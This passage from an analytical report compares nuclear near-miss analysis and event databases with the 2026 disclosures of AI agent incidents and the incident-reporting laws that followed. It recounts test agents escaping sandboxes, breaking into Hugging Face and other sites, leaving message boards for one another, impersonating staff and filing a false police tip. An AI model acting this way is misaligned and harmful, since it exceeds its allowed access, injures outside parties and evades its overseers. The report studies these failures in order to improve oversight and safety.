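The total is more than three times too high because the analyst accounted for bad luck but not good luck. This is reasonable for judging how close one event came to disaster, but it means the scores cannot simply be added together. Giving all 1,000 events the same score of 0.01, based only on the initial fault, would avoid the problem but lose what the events revealed about the safeguards.

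Later experience also suggests that the estimate was too high, at least as a forecast. Wheatley and colleagues count 3,440 reactor-years at US plants from 1980 onwards. A rate of 0.0023 per reactor-year implies about eight core damage accidents in that time, but there were none. The estimate could still have been right for the 1970s, because Three Mile Island prompted many changes to equipment and training. The programme's next report used the same method and put the frequency for 1980 and 1981 at 0.00016, about one-fourteenth as high. Sattison attributes the fall to more reliable systems and extra protection. Two years is a short period, though, and when one accident dominates the sum, any period without one will look safe.

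Wheatley and colleagues also found a very high frequency before Three Mile Island and a roughly hundredfold drop afterwards. This is only partial support, since they relied on US precursor data and had the same double-counting problem. Three Mile Island alone contributes almost half of their estimate for the whole history of US reactors. The 1970s figure was probably too high, but the size of the error depends on how that accident is scored.

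Sattison advises against using the programme's reports to judge long-term trends in risk, because the selection rules and models changed often. The individual scores are more useful for ranking events and deciding which to investigate further.

### How operators and governments share events

The NRC's programme covers only American plants, and Three Mile Island had shown that even one American plant could fail to learn from another. US utilities founded INPO in 1979 partly to collect and circulate operating experience. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, operators around the world founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) report in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* that WANO's database receives several thousand reports a year, including reports of very minor events. They understand the reports to be detailed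 and of high quality, but only member companies that agree to the terms can read them.

Governments have a separate scheme, the International Reporting System for Operating Experience. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a United Nations body, run it jointly. It had 37 participating countries in 2022, according to the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*. In each country, a national coordinator decides which events are of international interest. Each event report describes the plant, the event, its causes and consequences, the operator's response and the lessons for others. These reports include most of the information needed for a well-specified precedent, except exposure.

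NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experience* (2020) counts more than 4,300 reports, with about 80 new ones a year, down from a peak of 231 in 1985. With more than 400 reactors in the world, that is roughly one report a year for every five reactors. Reporting is voluntary, and the NEA and IAEA warn that a rise or fall in the number of reports is not evidence of a change in safety. The French regulator, ASN, gives a similar warning about its own counts, even though it encourages operators to report.

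As with the windshield fires, a known fault could still go unfixed. The NEA and IAEA found that some of the 246 reports from 2015 to 2017 described repeats of events already in the system, and inferred that plants had not always carried out the earlier fixes effectively. The lesson from Davis-Besse never reached the people who needed it, but these operators had access to the earlier reports through their governments.

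The agencies say they restrict access to encourage countries to be open with each other. That is plausible for a voluntary system, for the same reason that pilots report more freely to NASA than to the FAA. But secrecy is not always necessary. In the US, the NRC publishes both the event reports and its analyses of precursors. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* links to a public dashboard of every precursor since the programme began. However, US plants must file event reports even if they dislike the publicity, and plants may well be franker with WANO about who did what and why.

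### An independent database

Researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, built an open database because outsiders could not study the restricted ones. It had about 900 events by 2018 and later grew to about 1,250. More than 90% of the 900 had official sources. The researchers used news and academic articles for the rest, and left out any event they could not reasonably understand. This rule is stricter than the AI Incident Database's, but it is easier to follow when regulators have already investigated most of the events.

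The team also had to find a better measure of near misses than the International Nuclear Event Scale, which runs from 0 to 7. An event that kills one person scores at least 4, while one that nearly destroys a reactor but causes no harm can score no higher than 3. Wheatley and colleagues argue that if each level is about ten times as severe as the last, a one-in-ten chance of a level 7 accident is equivalent to a 6. Conditional core damage probabilities avoid this problem, but at the time only the US published them, so the researchers had to convert other countries' scores on the international scale into rough probabilities.

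They also worked with uneven reporting. North America supplied 55% of the events relevant to core damage but only 29% of the world's reactor-years. Northern and Western Europe supplied 23% of the events from 37% of the reactor-years, so North America appears to have had about three times as many events per reactor-year. More open reporting in America probably explains more of this gap than differences in the reactors do. Russia, China, Japan and India were less consistent about what they released. The database even lacks five minor events that Finland's regulator reported at one plant in 2008, although the team considers Finland fairly open.

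Pooling events from many countries still revealed things that one country's records might not. About a quarter of the events relevant to core damage happened when the reactor was starting up, powering down or already cold, but risk models often concentrate on reactors at full power. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2021) describes the team's own simplified models, which cover only reactors that are producing power and so would miss some of the events in the database.

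Serious nuclear incidents, like serious aviation incidents, have become too rare for useful statistics, so the IAEA encourages operators to collect lower-level events as well. Operators don't share most of these events outside the company, and Wheatley and colleagues repeat an IAEA description of them as "currently lost learning opportunities".

### Shared causes and events outside the model

The earlier storm example assumed that the second generator and the steam pump would fail independently. But one badly trained maintenance team may have serviced both. Ayoub and colleagues write that risk models usually leave out causes like this, which affect different systems and sometimes the whole plant. The paper assumes that between 0.02% and 2% of a system's failures have such a cause. At 2%, the shared cause adds 0.02 × 0.003, or 0.00006, to the original estimate of 0.00003, which triples it.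 At 0.02%, the estimate barely changes. There is too little evidence to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

Some events do not fit the model. Citing the NRC, Wheatley and colleagues report that the agency's risk models did not capture 30% of the US precursors of non-negligible significance between 2000 and 2010. This gives some idea of the size of the "everything else" category that Kaplan and Garrick proposed, but it is a share of events, not of risk, and it covers only omissions that produced a noticeable precursor. Precursor analysis is a good way to find such gaps because people choose the events from what happened instead of from the model's list.

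On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded the emergency generators. Three reactor cores melted. One earthquake caused all of these failures, at several reactors at once. A model that treated the failures as independent would have rated the combination almost impossible. Flooding was already a known danger, since a storm in 1999 had flooded part of the Blayais plant in France and disabled some of its safety equipment. According to Wheatley and colleagues, every major nuclear accident has had a forerunner like this.

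The tsunami that led to the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi also flooded Fukushima Daini, a four-reactor plant about 10 kilometres to the south, but Daini avoided core damage. One of its outside power lines had survived, so the operators could still read their instruments, and they managed the emergency extremely well. The near miss scored a 3 on the international scale. An analyst would want to know how likely the surviving power line was to fail, and whether another crew could have done as well.

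Wheatley and colleagues count five core damage accidents at commercial plants worldwide in about 15,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three at Fukushima. That is an average of about one per 3,000 reactor-years, while many plants' own models estimate less than one per 10,000. The gap is weaker evidence that the models are wrong if Fukushima counts as one accident, which lowers the average to one per 5,000. The average also includes plants with old designs that owners have since improved or closed.

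*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) is more critical of the risk models. It compared them with 99 past events and found that they underestimated the frequency of nuclear events costing more than a billion dollars by a factor of about 100. The costs included lost production, however, so an expensive shutdown could count even if the core was never in much danger. The events came from archives, newspapers and press wires, and Wheatley and colleagues consider that collection much poorer than their own. The comparison is better evidence that the models underestimate how often expensive events happen than that they underestimate the frequency of meltdowns by the same factor.

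The ETH team's regional estimates show how much one cause can change the result. For Japan, South Korea and India together, the precursor record gives a core damage frequency of about 1.4 in 10,000 per reactor-year without the events at the two Fukushima plants. Including them raises it to about 13.5 in 10,000. An analyst using the same method in February 2011 would have estimated roughly the lower figure.

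## What do the AI agent incidents disclosed in 2026 add to the record?

Most entries in the AI databases come from news coverage, but in the second half of 2026 several organisations published their own accounts of failures by AI agents. Some of these accounts included dated timelines and causes. An AI agent carries out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or a command line, so its mistakes can do damage directly. The three main cases all began in tests rather than in ordinary use.

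### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the public internet. It also ran them without some of the safeguards its commercial products have, to see the models' full ability.

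According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents got onto the internet on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test exercises and broke into its systems between 11 and 13 July. The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Most of the activity came from the research model.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that uses a language model to sift security alerts. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and published a notice on 16 July. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, got in touch the next day to ask whether its data was affected, unaware that its own agents were responsible.

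On 19 July an alert about agents inside OpenAI's systems led its staff to investigate. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July.

The agents ran commands on 41 of the "workers" that process Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Hugging Face's own safeguard ended the intrusion, and OpenAI's alert came six days later.

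OpenAI had already had several warnings. On 8 May, during training, an agent whose task was impossible without the internet tried to get online and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note for other agents in a shared internal service, and such notes grew into a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team saw some of this activity.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After the agents' activity knocked out the shared service on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, added new restrictions and reported a flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

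OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board in early July, although responders had found it the week before. The warning at Babcock & Wilcox had stalled in much the same way before Three Mile Island. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered a response sooner. Because it published those signals, an analyst can treat the break-in as the end of a two-month sequence and ask what would have happened if the on-call staff had stopped the test on 27 June.

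### Forms on real websites

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, according to a letter from members of Congress published by Rep. Casar's office. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in which it had. The earliest, in April, had gone unnoticed for about three months.

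In its account of 30 July, Anthropic explained that Claude had been told in the test instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the machines connected. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that helped run the tests had noticed.

On 9 October Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), on behaviour it considered much less severe. One of the report's four categories was Claude submitting sensitive forms on real websites.

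The best-documented example took place on 18 July. Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. Claude submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out submitting forms.

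Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the event, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and published its report two days after that. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then searched their records and found that the tip had gone to spam and had never reached them. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

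In the other example, agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department after their practice environments failed to load (Cross, 2026, *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*). One dated from May and 19 from August, and the department had processed none of them when they were discovered (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip*). Anthropic had notified the agencies involved by the time it published on 9 October. If someone had caught the first application in May, the agents might not have submitted the other 19 in August.

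Both cases did little harm, but Anthropic's own controls contributed little to that outcome. A spam filter kept the false tip from detectives. Under the NRC's method for scoring precursors, the filter would get no credit for having worked this time. A spam filter is also a weak defence against a plausible message from an apparent witness. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

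### An account from the target

In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes three events in October 2026 involving a company called Trajectory Labs. During an alignment evaluation, a test of whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. They did not get any private data.

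The report's summary gives only the month of the events, with no dates for their discovery or for any notice between the two organisations. It also doesn't say who noticed the agents or which defence worked. These details matter more than usual because there were three events, and an analyst would want to know whether anyone had discovered the first before the third took place. If so, the failure to stop the test would be a separate cause, as it was at OpenAI.

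### The cases against the checklist

The table compares the cases with the six items of a well-specified precedent. The last column uses the summary of Epoch AI's report.

| Item | Hugging Face | Anthropic's form submissions | Epoch AI's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed research model, with reduced safeguards | Claude Haiku 4.5 for the police tip | No model in the summary |
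| Sequence of events | Dated steps from 8 May onwards | Task, instructions and wording of the police tip; an outline of the visa case | Agents probed the site and impersonated staff |
| Causes | Software flaws, weak isolation and a model trained to be persistent; review of the response to early signals continues | A gap in the instructions, and a tendency that Anthropic calls "persistence" | None in the summary |
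| Safeguards | Isolation failed; alerts did not end the tests; Hugging Face cut off access | A spam filter stopped the tip; the visa forms were incomplete | No specific defence in the summary |
| Consequences | Agents ran commands on 41 workers and copied four private code repositories | A false tip in police records; 20 visa applications, none processed | No access to private data |
| Exposure | About 1,200 agents; a rate would need the number of comparable tests | A rate would need the number of similar web tasks | A rate would need the number of test runs |

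The record of the Hugging Face case comes close to the standard of the United 27 record. It has probably the most detailed public timeline of any AI failure, and OpenAI identifies both the safeguards that failed and those that worked. One lesson is that security controls must be independent of one another. Investigators learned the same lesson from United 27, where washers were missing from both windshields.

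Of the first five items, the information about the system involved is the weakest. After the windshield fires, the FAA could identify the other airliners at risk, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many other models would behave like a research model that has no public name and is now in restricted storage. The weakness was not confined to that model, since OpenAI reports that agents running on a different unreleased model regained administrator access to the shared service on 19 July, using material that earlier agents had left behind.

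Exposure is even harder to determine. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with Redwood Research to investigate the break-in and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Those numbers describe the size of one event, but to estimate how often such events happen, an analyst would need to know how many similar tests had passed without trouble.

Two other disclosures, in July and August, did give the number of runs. *Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an incident there from 25 to 28 July. AISI's agents had open internet access, and some of their safety filters were off. In 122 attempts at two exercises, AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to the technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes. None of the attempts succeeded, and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

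That is about one case for every six attempts, while Anthropic's three incidents in 141,006 runs come to about one in 47,000. The two rates are not comparable, so the gap doesn't show that AISI's agents were thousands of times more dangerous. AISI connected its agents to the internet and counted actions, several of which could have come from one attempt. Anthropic counted incidents in runs where internet access was possible but not certain.

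The incident rate calculated from Anthropic's figures depends heavily on the choice of denominator. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, in The Next Web, reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts brought Anthropic's total to four incidents. The fourth dated from January, and nobody found it until August. Four in 481 million is about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave Claude no chance to reach the internet and attack anyone. If so, they should not count as exposure, and the rate is higher.

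None of these figures applies directly to ordinary use. OpenAI argues that the guardrails in its products would have detected the break-in as unsafe. That may be right, but the test ran without those guardrails, so the incident provides no evidence of how often they would work.

### Sorting the causes

A detailed account of events can still leave their cause unclear. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, adapts methods that aviation uses to study human error. In those methods, a pilot's mistake is the last link in a chain that may begin with poor supervision or a management decision. The paper sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups.

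*System factors* stay the same from one task to the next. They include the training data, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that connects a model to its user and tools. *Contextual factors* are specific to a task, such as an ambiguous request, excessive access to tools or a webpage containing malicious text. *Cognitive errors* are visible failures in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to describe behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

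One incident will usually have causes from more than one group. To identify them, an investigator needs three kinds of evidence:

- activity logs, which contain the instructions, the outside information the agent received, its written reasoning and its actions, all with times attached
- system documentation, including the exact version and a history of changes, along with access to the system for reruns
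- information about the tools, such as what each one allowed the agent to do, what state it was in and what errors occurred

The written reasoning can help with all three groups of causes, though it does not always match the process that produced the action. The framework gives these possible explanations for the false police tip.

| Group | Possible cause | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
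| System | Training favoured finishing a task over stopping; the scaffolding let the form through | Training records, change history, scaffolding logs |
| Contextual | The task was open-ended, the website was live, and the list of prohibited actions omitted forms | Full instructions, a saved copy of the page, browser permissions |
| Cognitive | Claude did not recognise that real police would receive the tip, or recognised it and went ahead | Written reasoning, reruns of the task |

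The contextual causes are the best established, because Anthropic has described the task and the instructions. The cognitive error is much less certain, and the right fix depends on it. If Claude mistook the page for an exercise, clearer warnings about live websites might be enough. If it recognised that the police were real and submitted the tip anyway, a warning would do little, and Anthropic would need to change the training or block submissions altogether.

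Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to persistence, meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop. This fits the visa case, where the agents carried on after their practice environments failed to load, much better than the police tip, where nothing was blocking Claude and it made up a task and then completed it. Anthropic's claim allows for exceptions, but a database that put both cases under "persistence" would hide a difference that an engineer needs to know about.

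The tip also shows why log retention periods matter. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period when an investigation needs more time. They cite Anthropic's default of storing inputs and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic found the tip after 72 days, so the evidence would have been gone if the same limit had applied to its test logs. The police would still have had the message in a spam folder, but no reason to connect it to an AI company.

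AI investigators do have one advantage over their counterparts in aviation. A developer can rerun a model from the moment before it went wrong and change one detail at a time, whereas nobody could fly United 27 again with the washers in place. Anthropic reran a model this way in a follow-up to its July incidents. The instructions had wrongly told Claude that it was offline, so it may have believed its targets were simulated. Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that they were real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm, so mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could check the analysis.

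### How much outsiders can check

Apart from what the law required, most of these accounts were voluntary, and the organisation that ran the agents usually wrote them. That is a bigger problem for establishing the causes than the sequence of events. Hugging Face, the victim of one attack, had its own logs of more than 17,000 events, so OpenAI could not easily have misrepresented what happened there. It also disclosed more than OpenAI at first. In late July, before OpenAI published its full technical report, Forlini (2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face later corrected its wording on how long the attack lasted. The campaign took about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging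 Face's systems.

OpenAI's account is more believable because it includes embarrassing facts, above all the decision not to stop the test on 27 June. OpenAI also gave outsiders unusual access by sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts with Redwood Research and METR. They took no payment, though METR estimates that they used about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models.

But OpenAI decided which dates the outside investigators would cover, from 26 June to 13 July. Their scope did not include the warnings in May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation or its planned repairs. The equivalent for United 27 would be letting the NTSB examine the fire but not the earlier maintenance. The investigators could check what the agents did much more thoroughly than why the company had failed to stop them sooner.

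Anthropic acknowledges that its October report gives less detail because it withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", which is consistent with what the police found but does not address the police's complaint about the delay. Members of Congress had similar complaints about the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, and their letter asked for a complete timeline and METR's full findings.

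A larger problem is that voluntary accounts cover only what a company has found and chosen to publish. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents were behind a campaign in May that flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with malicious code. Outside researchers had already traced the campaign to OpenAI's agents, according to *Researchers say OpenAI agents were behind May hacking campaign targeting RubyGems* (Johnson, 2026). OpenAI's agents also took over a German website in the spring and used it as a message board. Reuters, quoted by Willison, reported that OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks before researchers made it public.

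Later that month, *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traced agent activity back to at least 6 March, two months or more before the RubyGems campaign and the break-in at Hugging Face. The researchers found three attempts to hack public data providers, one an Australian government website, and linked at least some of the activity to agents that others had attributed to OpenAI. They could find these events because the agents left traces on a public web service. If an agent misbehaves only inside a company's own systems, outsiders have no such traces to search.

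## Will the new reporting rules produce a better record?

A company can find failures in its own logs that leave no public trace, and a law can require the company to report them. But at the end of 2026, the binding laws cover only very serious harm, and the rules that cover most of that year's agent incidents are voluntary. The record will probably improve only a little until a binding rule covers smaller events.

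The table compares six sets of rules. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, those used for sensitive purposes such as deciding who gets credit or public benefits. Article 55 covers the most powerful general-purpose models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. The federal guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US standards agency (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cybersecurity agency (CISA). The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a draft scheme announced in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026).

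| | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | US federal guidance | SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Start date uncertain | In force | In force | Starts in early 2027 | Voluntary | Draft, voluntary |
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Organisations training or testing advanced agents | Organisations that choose to take part |
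| Trigger | "Serious incident" | "Serious incident" | "Critical safety incident" | Essentially California's | "Control incident" | AI security incident |
| Near misses | No | No | Only some deception by a model | As in California | Yes | Yes |
| Internal testing | Generally no | Disputed | Not excluded, but deception counts only outside tests designed to provoke it | As in California | Yes | No exclusion in the announcement |
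| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | None binding | "Timely" notice to those affected |
| Recipient | National authorities | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | NIST, NSA and CISA | A neutral body, not yet set up |
| Publication | No duty to publish reports | No duty to publish reports | Yearly summary without names, from 2027 | No duty to publish individual reports | Encouraged | Guidance, tests and detection rules |
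| Investigator | The provider, with the authorities | No independent investigation required | No independent investigation required | No independent investigation required | The developer; outside auditors recommended | Joint reviews by participants |

### What is already law

The AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, has been able to enforce Article 55 since August 2026. The Act set Article 73 to start the same month, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later. Article 73's duty to report incidents with high-risk systems has little practical effect until the rules that define those systems apply.

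California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, start at the beginning of 2027. Both give companies 72 hours to report instead of California's usual 15 days. They use essentially the same definition of an incident, so companies will have to report faster but not about more kinds of event.

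Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that an agent has broken out of a test. But after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October, a new White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) The task force then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Companies that want the government's goodwill may well comply with the task force's demand, even though it is not a law.

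One of several bills in Congress on the subject, H.R. 9333, would direct NIST to develop a programme for voluntary reports (U.S. Congress, *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, 2026). It would also provide for common definitions and a national database of AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws, according to the summary in House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. Representative Ross introduced the bill with two co-sponsors on 18 June, and it went to the Science Committee. It was still far from becoming law on 17 September. House committees had approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

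H.R. 9477, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require companies to report certain dangerous incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them. The department would have to inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours. PYMNTS lists attempts by a model to evade human oversight among the reportable events. Representative Moran, the bill's only sponsor, introduced it on 25 June, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, whose full title refers to independent evaluation and reporting, has broader support, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Two committees received it on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

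### The Hugging Face breach under each rule

One might expect almost any reporting law to cover this case. California officials said that it fell below the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from a research organisation that studies AI governance. SB 53 counts four kinds of event as a critical safety incident, as Sidhu and colleagues set out:

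- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
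- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the damage was far below a billion dollars, which rules out the first three. The fourth is closer, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests would not clearly apply. But someone would still have to show that the agents had deceived the company and that this had made a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer makes that judgement first, about its own model, and has obvious reasons to decide that the incident does not qualify.

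The threshold makes more sense if the law is meant to alert emergency services to a disaster, but it is much too high for learning from incidents. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far had clearly met it, so an analyst who relied on California's reports could conclude that little had happened in 2026.

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, but whether it had to is disputed. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta doubt that the security breach fits any of these. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable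 but that future ones may not be.

A second doubt is whether the rules cover the kind of model involved. The legal commentary in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. That exclusion could cover the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. If a future incident involves only such a model, the company could argue that the Act does not apply, however much damage the model does. This gap is serious because companies test their strongest models before release, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

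Even so, the AI Office has used its new powers. The Commission confirmed in late August that the Office had sent requests for information to more than 30 providers, according to Huxiu. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies here.

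Those requests could fill in some of what OpenAI left out of its public account. The public may not see the answers, however, because the Act doesn't require the Office to publish them. GovAI adds that EU rules don't require an independent investigation, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

OpenAI handled the RubyGems campaign differently. According to a Commission spokesperson cited in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the AI Office knew about the campaign and was in contact with OpenAI, but the company had not filed a formal incident report. The article presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but concedes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be to require a report. OpenAI's agents therefore attacked outsiders in two incidents within a few months, and the company formally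 reported at most one. An unclear threshold is a problem for statistics as well as enforcement, because nobody can estimate the reporting rate if companies interpret the threshold differently or if one company's interpretation changes from month to month.

The federal guidance would easily cover the breach. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and thereby compromises its operator's controls. The action does not have to affect anyone outside the company, so the notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May could qualify, and the agent that tried and failed to get online on 8 May would probably be a near miss. If a rule like this had existed and OpenAI had followed it, the government could have received its first report two months before the break-in.

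The definition also deliberately excludes cases where an attacker directs the agent. If a malicious webpage tricks an agent into stealing files, the agencies count the agent as instructed and would treat the theft as an ordinary cybersecurity incident. Hoefer considers this distinction important because a model that crosses a boundary by itself needs a different fix from one that somebody has tricked. An analyst estimating how often agents steal files would still need both kinds of report, ideally in one place.

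### Deadlines

A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident does nothing about slow detection. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip and another nine to tell the police, so it would have met a 15-day deadline of this kind.

The laws also cover notice to governments, although the victim may need the warning most. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

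The simplest remedy is to set separate deadlines for the warning and the explanation. A company could tell the victim within a day or two that something had happened, and then have several weeks to establish the cause. This would also produce better records. Many causes take more than 72 hours to find, and a single 72-hour deadline tempts companies to file a vague report and consider the matter closed. NIST, NSA and CISA sensibly treat coordination with affected parties, notice to the government and public disclosure as three separate practices.

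### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI published its brief in September 2026, a month before the federal guidance. The brief recommends seven changes to the EU and state rules. The table lists each change, what it would add to the record, and an obvious objection to it.

| Recommendation | What it would add | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Cases in which a safeguard worked | Agents could generate thousands of them |
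| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The settings in which the main 2026 cases began | Companies would have to reveal unreleased work |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Causes that a company might leave out | Few investigators have the skills and the independence |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Whose agent did it | An escaped agent might lose its identifying marks |
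| Specify which data developers must preserve | Logs that outlast a slow discovery | Storage costs, and more personal data at risk |
| Pilot safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly | Embarrassing detail | Victims could find it harder to hold anyone responsible |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | Evidence about which repairs work | Attackers could learn about weaknesses before everyone has fixed them |

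Preserving data seems to offer the most benefit for the burden it imposes. The burden is modest, and investigators can't recover a log once it has been deleted. The privacy objection is also weaker for the 2026 incidents than for ordinary products, because test logs mostly contain the agent's own activity rather than customers' conversations.

Better attribution would have helped in both the Hugging Face and RubyGems cases. An identifier on each agent's traffic could immediately show which company was responsible, as long as the agent could not remove it.

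### How many reports are too many?

The recommendation on near misses would help risk analysis the most, but it would also create the most work. The federal guidance defines a near miss as an event that presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. It also advises developers to build their security on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses. Together, the definition and the advice imply that near misses will be routine.

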